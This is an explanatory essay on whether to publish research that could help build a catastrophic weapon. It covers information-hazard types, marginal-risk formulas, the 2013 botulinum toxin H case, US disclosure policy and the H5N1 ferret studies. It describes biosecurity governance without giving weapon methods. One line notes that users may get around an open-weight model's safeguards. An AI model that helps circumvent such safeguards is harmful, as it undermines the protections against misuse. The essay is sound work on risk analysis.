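# Deciding whether to publish knowledge that could help build a catastrophic weapon

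## The decision and the terms it needs

A scientist who finishes a study usually publishes all of it: the result, the data and the method. In a few fields this can be dangerous, because the details that help colleagues might also help someone build a weapon. The scientist then has to choose what to release. When the weapon could harm people all over the world, the special test is whether disclosing the finding would raise the probability of a global catastrophe compared with not disclosing it, and by how much.

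In 2013, researchers who thought they had found a new type of bacterial toxin faced such a choice. They reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it, and asked to publish the finding without placing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. The journal agreed because there was no known treatment. Lewis, Millett and colleagues describe the consequences in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018). The researchers had tried to act responsibly, but withholding the sequence kept most other groups from working on a treatment and made it harder for anyone to find out how dangerous the toxin was. When other laboratories did receive samples of the bacterium, their tests contradicted the papers on both how far the toxin differed from known ones and whether antitoxins worked.

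### Dual-use research and information hazards

The toxin papers are an example of dual-use research, which can be used for both good and harm. Much of biology fits this description. An account of how a common drug works helps doctors, but could also help someone who wants a germ that the drug no longer stops. Lewis and colleagues argue that no clear line separates harmful findings from harmless ones, and that most findings add a little to what is already in the open literature. They also think the main security concern in biology is shifting from materials to information. Information is harder to contain than a sample locked in a laboratory, because nobody can recall a paper that people have already downloaded.

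The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this kind of danger an "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, when the information may do harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". The harm can be minor, so telling a friend how a film ends counts. A post for Convergence Analysis, a research group, explains that a finding can be an information hazard even if it never causes harm, since the term refers to a risk. The post recommends "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, and advises against applying the label to biological research as a whole.

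Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Four of the forms matter for weapons.

A data hazard is the danger posed by specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. A general idea can also be dangerous without any details, and this is called an idea hazard. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be all the guidance a well-equipped developer needs, and every other government can learn from a working bomb that the effort can succeed.

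An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing to an idea or data, even where these are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and drawing attention to one shortens the search. Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In a much grimmer example from Lewis and colleagues, Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, and Japan concluded that those powers thought such weapons useful and began its own programme.

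A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy even if no one has written it down. Bostrom mentions companies that imitate a rival's processes or organisational structure. In weapons work, the example would be how an earlier programme organised its people and tasks.

These distinctions affect what a researcher can achieve by withholding information. The researchers who withheld the toxin's sequence dealt with a data hazard, but readers could still learn from their papers that a toxin without an antidote might exist. The published explanation of why the sequence was missing also showed readers that it was worth having. Bostrom thinks, however, that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to do nothing, since the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own.

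### Mass killing, global catastrophe and extinction

A weapon can kill many people without threatening the world. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo hoped to wipe out everyone but its own members, but its nerve-agent attacks were local. The test is what a disclosure would enable someone to do, whatever their aims.

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe damage to humanity worldwide. Scholars have not agreed on how much damage counts as severe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports two thresholds from the literature. One is 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The other, used by the Global Challenges Foundation, is the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1 and 5 per cent of humanity, so it was a global catastrophe by the lower threshold but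 not by the higher one. Two careful people who apply the same test to a finding about a disease that severe could therefore disagree only because they use different thresholds.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A nuclear war could be catastrophic without being existential. In one set of models that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, a war between Russia and the United States kills over 5 billion people, mostly through crop failure and famine, though another team of modellers expects much less smoke and a milder outcome. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, judged in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would most likely still leave survivors, because people are too numerous and widely scattered. Vermeer also calculated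 that a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive.

American law also separates these categories. The definitions in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security* apply "catastrophic incident" to events that cause extraordinary casualties or damage in an area, global catastrophic risk to harm to civilisation at the global scale, and existential risk only to human extinction. Most philosophers would also count a collapse from which humanity never recovers as existential, though they disagree on the exact definition, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys several competing ones. For a decision about publishing, this upper boundary probably matters less than the lower one, because a finding that could help someone kill a billion people is grave whether or not the survivors could rebuild.

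### What the test lets through

Ordinary security review applies a broader test, roughly whether the work could do serious harm, so it stops much more. For example, the current American policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), prohibits federal funding for the areas of biology that its drafters consider most dangerous. These include work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, among them easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the undermining of vaccines (Clemson University, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). Earlier federal rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones are based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026).

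The policy appears to cover all pathogens, whether or not they could cause a pandemic, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Federal agencies had already paused 40 projects in 2025, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Most of those projects would probably pass a test limited to the risk of global catastrophe. The American Society for Microbiology objected that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports.

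The toxin papers would very likely pass as well. Lewis and colleagues describe the worst case there as a new weapon of terror, well short of a global catastrophe, because even states with weapons programmes had trouble spreading highly lethal toxins over large populations. They consider a 2001 study much more serious. In it, Australian researchers working on pest control altered an animal virus and found that it killed vaccinated animals. The worry was that someone might do the same to a related human disease. Since the worst case here threatened civilisation, they conclude that publishing needed stronger reasons.

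The difference is easier to see outside biology. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) reports that there was no cheap and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Landlords had good reason to be annoyed, but a test for global catastrophe would have given no reason to withhold the method.

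A finding that passes a test for catastrophic risk may still be wrong to publish. Information that would help someone murder a thousand people can fall below every threshold for a global catastrophe, but criminal law, export controls and ordinary conscience still apply to it. The case for a separate, narrower test is that a worldwide catastrophe may be impossible to undo, so preventing one can justify restrictions that would do too much damage if they covered all dual-use research.

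Ordinary review also misses some work that a test for catastrophe would catch. The American rules in force when Lewis and colleagues wrote applied only to certain kinds of experiment on certain listed organisms, and the researchers could easily imagine hazardous work that met neither condition. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of high-risk pathogen research, told reporters that the 2026 policy could turn out too lenient as well as too strict, according to 虎嗅网.

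### What a researcher can vary

The first choice is whether to do the work at all. Bostrom points out that people can reduce a hazard without censorship by putting less effort into discovering certain things. Lewis and colleagues also favor deciding early, because a public dispute over a finished paper draws attention to it and shows would-be attackers which approaches experts fear. A researcher who already has the result can make this choice only about follow-up studies.

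The remaining choice is which parts of the work to publish. A researcher can reveal only that a result exists, or add the data, the method, the code and finally tools that others can use without understanding them. Shevlane and Dafoe, who write mainly about artificial intelligence, note that a paper without code or tools is harder for less skilled attackers to apply. It is also harder for less skilled defenders to apply. Leaving out the tools may also only delay attackers, since a publication often prompts other people to build the missing tools.

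The audience can vary too. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu wants legitimate researchers to have access to sensitive biological data but objects to posting it where "no one can track who downloads it". Managed access schemes instead share material with vetted users under conditions. A University of Washington team used a simple version in 2019 for Grover, a program that writes fake news. The team published the code, but for some months gave the larger versions of the model only to researchers who asked by email.

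Another choice is when to publish. People who find a flaw in software commonly warn the maker first and tell the public later. OpenAI borrowed this practice in 2019 for its text generator GPT-2, which it released in stages because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false reviews and news. Two master's students then replicated and published a version of the model to show that holding part of it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe use the episode to question the analogy with software. A software maker can often write a repair within weeks and send it to every user, so a delay can prevent harm. When no repair is expected, a delay may only postpone the harm.

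Finally, a researcher can choose how prominently to publish. They can publicize a finding with a press release about its dangers, or put it in a specialist journal, in technical language, without discussing misuse. Publishing quietly reduces attention hazards more than any other option. Lewis and colleagues list it as a possible measure, but warn that it has drawbacks and may stop working as scientific literature becomes easier for outsiders to read.

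### The test and four answers to it

The test for each version of the release is its marginal risk, which is the probability of a global catastrophe if the release goes ahead minus the probability if it does not.

The world without the disclosure still carries risk. An alarming paper may add almost none if attackers would have the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. A paper may also lower the risk by warning defenders or helping them find a remedy. The comparison counts only catastrophes, so it leaves out faster medical progress and the other ordinary benefits of open science. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly limit their own framework to security, so they call it one input to a decision about publishing. Someone still has to decide how much added risk is too much and what benefits could justify it.

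People who accept the question give four answers to it:

- Publish by default, and leave it to those who want secrecy to make their case. The American government took roughly this position on fundamental research in 1985, when it concluded that the results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".
- Withhold potent detail: announce the finding and any warning that follows from it, but keep back the technical particulars that would help an attacker most.
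- Weigh each case, by comparing what every available form of release would do for attackers and for defenders.
- Restrict a narrow tier, so that strict controls apply to the small body of knowledge most closely tied to a global catastrophe and everything else stays open.

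## How to express the risk that a disclosure adds

Splitting the guess into factors makes it easier to estimate how likely a global catastrophe is with a given paper in print, and how likely without it. The number of people or groups capable of attempting the weapon, multiplied by the chance that each of them tries in a given year, gives the expected number of attempts that year. Multiplying this by the chance that an attempt succeeds, and by the chance that a success becomes a global catastrophe, gives the expected number of catastrophes per year. When that number is small, it is close to the yearly probability of a catastrophe.

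The marginal risk is the difference between two such calculations, with and without the disclosure. If the disclosure changes only the attackers' chance of success, and also prompts some better defence, the difference is:

added risk per year = N × t × (p₁ − p₀) × g − B

N is the number of capable actors, and t is the chance that each tries in a year. The chance that an attempt succeeds is p₀ without the disclosure and p₁ with it, and g is the chance that a success becomes a global catastrophe. B is the risk that better defence removes.

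Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 actors are capable and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, which makes about one attempt every five years. A disclosure raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 to 3 per cent, and one success in ten becomes a global catastrophe. The yearly risk of catastrophe then rises from 0.02 to 0.06 per cent, so before any defence the disclosure adds 0.04 percentage points. If the disclosure also serves as a warning and leads to defences that halve the risk, the total falls to 0.03 per cent and the disclosure adds 0.01 points. Defences that removed more than two-thirds of the risk would leave the world safer than before the disclosure.

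An older formula, found in notes on information hazards by Nonlinear, an organisation that helps start projects on long-term risks, has only two terms. In it, the value of a public statement is the gain in humanity's chance of survival from better preparedness, minus the increase in risk from what bad actors learn. This is the same comparison with the sign reversed. The longer expression is more useful in an argument because two people who disagree about the total can identify which factor they disagree about.

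An attack usually takes several steps, all of which have to work, so we can split its chance of success further. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the chances of the steps, estimating each on the assumption that the earlier ones worked. If an attack needs three steps with chances of 10, 20 and 50 per cent, its overall chance of success is 1 per cent. A paper that raised the chance of the hardest step to 30 per cent would triple that figure, while a paper that made the easiest step certain would only double it.

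### More attackers and more attempts

The short expression holds N and t fixed, but a disclosure may change both. A simpler method makes more people capable, and publicity gives the idea to people who were already capable. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each makes, because AI could both draw in new attackers and let each attacker work faster. In the invented example, if publicity also doubled the chance that each actor tries, the yearly risk would reach 0.12 per cent, and the disclosure would add 0.10 percentage points instead of 0.04.

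A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The estimated risk rose in seven of them. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and none was the main cause. These estimates are tentative and concern cybercrime, but they are a reason to calculate the full risk both with and without the disclosure whenever a finding is likely to attract attention.

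For biology, the fullest worked version is *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), by Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation. It covers individuals or very small groups who try to start an epidemic. Righetti multiplies the number of people able to do so by the chance that each tries, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the likely deaths. He repeats the calculation for a future in which AI systems give much better practical help and nobody has added safeguards. The estimated yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent. The ranges are very wide, from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent for the first figure and from 0.15 to 13 per cent for the second.

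In this calculation, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because the newly capable people come mostly from groups whose members Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Judging a disclosure only by how many more people it enables would therefore overstate the added risk.

Righetti counts an attack as an epidemic once it causes 10,000 deaths, a thousandth of the lower threshold for a global catastrophe. Only some of the added epidemics would grow that large, so estimating the added risk of global catastrophe also requires multiplying Righetti's result by the fraction that would.

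Anterola and colleagues use expected harm, which also combines small events with large ones. A thousand attacks that each kill ten people have the same expected death toll, 10,000, as a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10 million, but only the second raises the probability of a global catastrophe.

To compare ways of releasing an AI model, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a number for how widely people can use it. Ordinary public access counts as 1, access for approved users is below 1, and a model that anyone can download and alter may be above 1. This multiplier carries over well to publishing, where a researcher could apply it to managed access to a dataset. It is a simplification, though, because vetting can greatly shrink the audience without keeping out the few people who would misuse the data.

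### The world without the disclosure

Every factor needs a baseline value that assumes the disclosure does not happen. Murray and colleagues estimate this baseline first, mainly from past incidents and historical rates, and then add the effect of AI. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a procedure for openly released AI models that follows a similar order. Its users specify the threat, study the existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence of added risk. Finally, they assess how hard the added risk would be to defend against and how uncertain the analysis is.

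According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a model that merely matches cheap existing tools adds little risk, but even a correct baseline at release does not settle how much harm will follow. Its example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around its safeguards. Later modifications can weaken those safeguards further. Papers can also become more dangerous after release. Nonlinear's notes list information that is harmless now but becomes dangerous when technology advances, so p₁ in the expression can keep rising for years after publication.

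Each publication also changes the baseline for judging the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small additions to risk build up to a large one. Suppose a journal accepts any paper that adds less than 0.02 points, and twenty papers add 0.015 points each. Every paper passes, because the editors compare it with a world that already contains the earlier ones, but together they add 0.3 points. A limit on the risk from each paper therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the total. The report also suggests that strengthening society's defences as the technology advances could keep the additions small.

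### A shortcut: potency and counterfactual rarity

Nobody will estimate all these factors for every paper. Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain proposed a quicker, two-question screen in a 2020 post for Convergence Analysis, for people whose work relates to advanced technology or catastrophic risks.

The researcher first considers potency, which depends on how many people the information could affect, how strongly and for how long. If potency is low, the researcher can go ahead without worrying about information hazards. If it is high, the researcher then considers counterfactual rarity, meaning how few other people already have the information or will soon have it. Rarity tends to be high when a discovery takes specialised knowledge or is counterintuitive, and when others have little incentive to look for it.

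The knowledge that a nuclear weapon can be built is potent but no longer rare, so hiding it would achieve nothing. Aird and Shovelain recommend strengthening the next obstacle to building one instead, for example by controlling nuclear materials. A new way to engineer a virus could be both potent and rare. In that case, they advise thinking further about the danger and considering limits on the information, such as sharing only part of it or telling only some people.

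Potency corresponds roughly to g in the expression, and rarity to the gap between p₁ and p₀. If every capable attacker already has the knowledge, that gap is zero no matter how terrible the weapon is, so the answer to the second question can be enough to end the inquiry.

The screen can fail because people may overlook information that is already public. Nonlinear's notes give the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules. Such poisonings had long been feasible, but a spate of them began only after publicity. Someone who counted how many people could find the idea would have called it common and stopped there, even though publicity was about to raise t.

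A disclosure's value for defence is screened separately. Aird and Shovelain suggest asking the same two questions about beneficial information, namely how potent it is and how rare. A cure for cancer would be potent and rare, so it would be worth spreading. The advice to wash one's hands is potent but already familiar, so clean water would help more than further publicity. A finding that reveals both a danger and the way to a remedy can be potent and rare as a harm and as a benefit. The researcher then has strong reasons both for and against publishing, and has to judge which is stronger.

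### Ten years of early warning for attackers

Often, the knowledge is not widely known yet but will be later. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, written for newcomers to the field, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) use an example they call contrived to show how much risk a disclosure can add by making knowledge public a few years early. In their example, a new design for a biological weapon "represents 5% of catastrophic biorisk over the next 30 years". If nobody discloses it now, others will rediscover it and it will become widely known in exactly ten years.

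Disclosing the design today would expose the world to it for 30 years instead of 20. Bakerlee and Alexanian assume that risk grows in proportion to the years of exposure, so the risk from this design rises by half. They conclude that the chance of a worldwide biological catastrophe within those 30 years could go up by 2.5 percentage points.

That figure is right only if 5 per cent is an absolute probability, meaning that the design has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe during the 20 years it is public. Ten more years would then raise the chance to 7.5 per cent. But the wording more naturally describes a share of the total risk, in which case the answer depends on how large the total is.

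Suppose the total risk of a biological catastrophe over the 30 years is 4 per cent. A 5 per cent share of that risk is 0.2 percentage points. Increasing those 0.2 points by half adds 0.1 points, so the total rises from 4 to 4.1 per cent. That increase is one twenty-fifth of 2.5 points. The two readings would agree only if a biological catastrophe within the 30 years were certain.

The smaller figure, an added risk of 0.1 percentage points, is still serious. It is one chance in a thousand, which means 10,000 expected deaths for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The correction matters because the decision-maker has to weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing, and a 25-fold error could easily reverse the decision.

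Rough scoring would hide such an error. In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) describe a review procedure they designed for a RAND research centre, in which researchers score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. They acknowledge that probabilities of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent fall in the same band, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold, and they suggest calculating expected harm directly for unlikely but grave events.

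### Adding defence to the example

The 30-year example leaves out defenders, who could also use the ten years. The calculation below includes them, using purely illustrative figures. While the design is public, it carries a risk of 0.01 points a year, the rate that follows from the 4 per cent total. Defenders need five years after learning of the design to produce a countermeasure, which halves the risk. No attacker has the design until it becomes public.

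The three options are to publish now, wait for the rediscovery in year 10, or tell only the defenders now. The table shows the risk in percentage points.

| Option | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 | Years 16–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| Tell only defenders now | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.100 |

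Publishing adds 0.05 points of risk compared with waiting, even though it gets the countermeasure ready ten years sooner. This is because both options include five years in which attackers have the design and nobody has a countermeasure. Publishing only makes those years come earlier, and it adds ten years at the reduced risk. Telling only the defenders removes the unprotected years, so it gives the lowest total risk if nothing leaks.

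The comparison changes if some attackers, such as a state weapons programme, already have the design in secret. Let s be the yearly risk from these attackers during the first decade, as a fraction of the full yearly risk from public knowledge. Waiting then adds ten years of risk at 0.01 × s per year, for a total of 0.125 + 0.1s. The total for publishing is still 0.175, because the full yearly risk already includes the secret attackers. Publishing is therefore less risky than waiting only when s exceeds 0.5, meaning that the secret attackers alone pose more than half the risk that everyone would pose if the design were public.

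### How the assumptions move the result

Publishing is better than waiting when s is larger than the share of the risk that the countermeasure leaves. If the countermeasure removed 80 per cent of the risk, publishing would be better once s passed 0.2. If it removed none, publishing could never be better. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect many biological weaknesses to be vastly harder to repair than software flaws, and on that view s would have to be high to justify publishing them. Disclosing a software flaw is justified even with only a few secret attackers if the repair is nearly complete.

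If the countermeasure takes longer to develop, the risks from publishing and from waiting rise by the same amount, as long as it can be finished within 30 years in both cases. With a delay of 12 years instead of five, publishing adds 0.21 points of risk and waiting adds 0.16, so the gap is still 0.05. But a longer delay can make telling defenders early more useful. Their head start reduces the risk by 0.025 points when the work takes five years and by 0.05 when it takes ten or more.

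The risk that publishing adds depends on when someone else would find the design. When no attacker holds the design in secret, each year of delay lowers the risk by 0.005 points, so a design that others will announce next year is hardly worth hiding. If nobody else would ever find it, publishing would add the full 0.175 points. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect that someone else will probably disclose a dangerous idea eventually, but they note that this can take a long time. Darwin, for example, had the idea of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. A commenter quoted by Nonlinear would disclose early only if they knew that someone else was about to, since a disclosure that is merely possible may never happen.

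Changing the yearly risk does not change the order of the options. If the 5 per cent is absolute, every total in the table is 25 times larger, so publishing adds 4.375 percentage points of risk and waiting adds 3.125. Waiting is still safer by this test, but publication would need to offer greater benefits to justify the higher risk.

The assumption of a constant yearly risk is more questionable. Weapons that are hard to build today may be easier to build in 20 years, which would make the first decade less dangerous than the later ones. If the yearly risk in that decade were a quarter of the later rate, early publication would raise the design's 30-year risk by an eighth in the original example, rather than by half. Better general defences would instead make the later years less dangerous. Bakerlee and Alexanian favour measures that work against many threats at once, such as cleaner indoor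 air and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly. If such measures arrived in year 10 regardless of what anyone published, halved the risk and made a specific countermeasure unnecessary, waiting would bring the 30-year risk to 0.100 points. With early publication it would still be 0.175, because the design would have been public during the years before those defences arrived.

The result of telling only defenders depends on whether the design stays secret. If it leaks at once, the outcome is the same as publishing. If there are no secret attackers, telling defenders is better than waiting as long as the chance of an immediate leak is below one in three. If nothing leaks, telling defenders is also better than publishing at every value of s below 1, because the defenders get the same head start and the other potential attackers get nothing for ten years. On these assumptions, the need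 to warn defenders is not enough to justify full publication on security grounds. It would also have to be true either that a small group cannot keep the secret or that nobody knows in advance who the useful defenders are.

The same commenter thinks the second claim is usually wrong in biology, because the people who matter for reducing a given risk are few and well known. Bakerlee and Alexanian also accept that careful disclosure to a few people able to develop countermeasures will sometimes be right. But limiting disclosure to a small group can leave out people who are needed, as happened with the toxin sequence in 2013.

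## The case for publishing by default

People who favour publishing by default doubt that anyone can identify all the people who could use a dangerous finding for protection. These include doctors, vaccine developers, diagnostic laboratories and the officials who watch for outbreaks. Advocates believe that such people vastly outnumber those who want to cause a catastrophe, and that the one who finds the remedy may work in a field the discoverer knows nothing about. They conclude that a researcher should publish the whole study unless someone can give a specific reason to hold part of it back.

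Publication also lets other scientists check a finding. Ronald Atlas, a biologist and bioweapons expert, agreed with the 2013 decision to withhold the toxin sequence. But in NPR's *Why Scientists Held Back Details on a Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014), he worried about how often journals would do this, because biologists make progress by replicating and building on one another's work.

Secrecy creates security risks of its own. Lewis and colleagues point out that it can slow the response to an emergency. It can also leave well-meaning researchers unaware of a danger, so that they recreate it by accident. This risk was a large part of why the Australian government thought it safer to publish the 2001 animal-virus study.

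Lewis and colleagues also pass on an argument from Carlson's 2003 paper on the spread of biological technologies. Carlson argued that people can identify which possible misuses are really dangerous, and counter those quickly, only if know-how circulates freely. On this argument, censorship would drive worrying research "underground", where other scientists cannot see it, rather than stop it. The claim about censorship is a prediction of how researchers would react to restrictions, and Lewis and colleagues introduce it with "perhaps".

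Trying to suppress a finished paper can also backfire, because the dispute draws attention to it. Lewis and colleagues add that this publicity can reward people seeking notoriety or citations, so it may encourage more hazardous work. An early decision would also avoid the dispute, so this argument does not favour openness in general.

Present-day supporters of the default usually allow exceptions. Speaking about AI models for biology at a 2025 workshop, Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison recommended "open science by default" unless there are "very, very specific needs" for controlled access (National Academies, *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research*, 2025). Gitter said that in extreme cases scientists might not want to do the research at all, and that they should consider this long before they have anything to release. Gitter also observed that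 many developers of these tools ignore journals and post their models online themselves. Rules that only journals enforce would not reach those developers.

Another speaker at the workshop, Nick Sofroniew, gave an example of a drawback of restriction. His company, EvolutionaryScale, had removed millions of viral sequences from a protein model's training data as a precaution. The model stayed useful for most purposes, but Sofroniew said it lost some of its value for researchers who study viruses or develop vaccines.

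### The American default since 1985

The United States adopted openness as official policy during the Cold War. The Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, applies to federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires control over such research, the government has to classify it. Each agency must consider classification before it awards a grant and review its projects periodically afterwards. The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, except those set by statute.

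The directive responded to fears about the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that a significant amount of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication were only a minor source. The directive also described the free exchange of ideas as vital to American science, and so to the country's economic and physical security. These were sensible reasons for a country competing with a rival state, but they offer little guidance on research that could contribute to a global catastrophe, because a policy can be right for nearly all papers and still be wrong for the few that might help someone kill millions.

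Academics welcomed the directive, although *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), the directive's framework has largely persisted, and in 2024 the JASON group concluded that its principles were still valid. Biological research is now also subject to separate rules on safety and security.

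NSDD-189 leaves the government little room between openness and secrecy. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018) explains that officials who follow the directive cannot have part of a paper removed unless they invoke export controls. Classifying the whole paper is also impractical once researchers have done the work in an open laboratory. Researchers can still choose to withhold details themselves, as the toxin team did.

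### Why disclosure works for software

How much defenders gain from a disclosure depends more on what they can do with the details than on how many of them there are. One successful attacker can cause a catastrophe, and even thousands of defenders cannot prevent it if no remedy exists.

Defenders can usually do a lot about a software flaw. A repair is quick to write and distribute and, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, it removes the weakness completely. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the same flaw on their own, because finding a software flaw is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing the flaw therefore gives attackers little new information and prompts a nearly complete defence, at least if the maker has had time to repair it first.

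Shevlane and Dafoe also describe work by the legal scholar Peter Swire, who compared open-source software with military defences. Flaws in public code are hard to hide, and outsiders who learn of them can improve the code. An army that published the location of its landmines would help the enemy and learn little in return.

Many biological weaknesses lack the features that make disclosure work for software. Scientists may be unable to make a vaccine at all, and Shevlane and Dafoe give HIV as an example. Even when they know how to make one, production is slow. A vaccine matched to a new influenza strain takes at least three to six months to produce with the usual egg-based method, according to *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain‐of‐function research?* (Adam, Magee and colleagues, 2017). Health workers then have to give it to people, whereas a software company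 can repair millions of computers remotely.

The software model fits nuclear weapons even less well. Shevlane and Dafoe consider what would have happened if researchers had published details of uranium enrichment in the 1960s. India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities, but not much better at protecting their own. Civil defence planners benefit from knowing how large an explosion might be and how dangerous the fallout is, but a centrifuge blueprint does not help them build a better bunker. Defenders may therefore need to know what a weapon can do, but not how to make it.

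Some biological cases do resemble software. Shevlane and Dafoe think it could weigh in favour of publishing if scientists can develop a treatment reasonably quickly. The case for openness is stronger still if a treatment already exists and only needs testing, as turned out to be true of the toxin from California.

### Botulinum toxin H

Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health found the apparently untreatable toxin in a sample from a baby with botulism. The team called it type H, and it appeared to be the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years.

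NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), which draws partly on emails obtained by its reporters under California's public records law, reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for the bacterium in 2011. In May 2012 Arnon met officials from several agencies, who wanted it so that they could test the antitoxin in the national stockpile. Four months later Michael Kurilla, who directed biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health, wrote that he had run out of ways to persuade Arnon. If the talks stayed unproductive, Kurilla would "declare defeat" over what might be a serious weakness in the country's defences.

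The papers came out in October 2013 without the sequence. One of the journal's reviewers had warned that leaving it out would make the papers of little value to medicine or biodefence. The reviewer agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but wanted the team to wait a year or two until countermeasures existed and then publish everything. The editors had expected Arnon to share the data with reputable scientists.

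Other botulism researchers asked for access and did not get it. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School told NPR that Arnon had responded by suggesting he search online for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel wanted at least part of the sequence, because without it laboratories could not identify patients poisoned by this toxin. Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, wrote to the journal that without the materials and data, nobody could judge whether the toxin was new.

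The California department had told reporters that federal agencies wanted the sequence withheld, but later admitted this was wrong. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) wrote on behalf of the federal health department that the government had neither reviewed the manuscripts nor recommended withholding anything.

The CDC finally received the bacterium in January 2014. In December, NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that the stockpiled antitoxin worked. The toxin was a natural hybrid of two known types, and the antitoxin already contained antibodies against it. The same month, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration published the sequence. They knew of the CDC's early results, which made the release seem less risky.

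The full study appeared in June 2015. Its first author, Susan Maslanka of the CDC, told the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP that the California team might have reached a different result because it used an older military antitoxin, which may have been weaker. She said this was a guess.

The CDC therefore waited more than two years to receive the bacterium, and within another year it had a reassuring answer. The California department told NPR that it had proceeded carefully because there was no immediate threat. But being careful also meant finding out whether the country had a working treatment, and the department's caution delayed that test.

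This is strong evidence for sharing with qualified laboratories, but weaker evidence for publishing to everyone. The CDC needed the bacterium itself, which a journal article could not have supplied. The geneticist Paul Keim, who had chaired the federal advisory board on biosecurity, thought the journal was right to spread the warning and leave out what an attacker could use. But he complained, CIDRAP reports, that other laboratories should have received the bacterium sooner and the sequence in confidence, perhaps with a fixed date for its full release. CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin* reports that other experts, including four editors of the journal mBio, also praised the withholding.

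### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The dispute over H5N1, a bird flu, involved a much larger possible catastrophe. H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but about 60 per cent of those known to have caught it have died. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported that they had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers often use ferrets to study human influenza. Until then, scientists had not known whether H5N1 could ever spread between mammals in this way.

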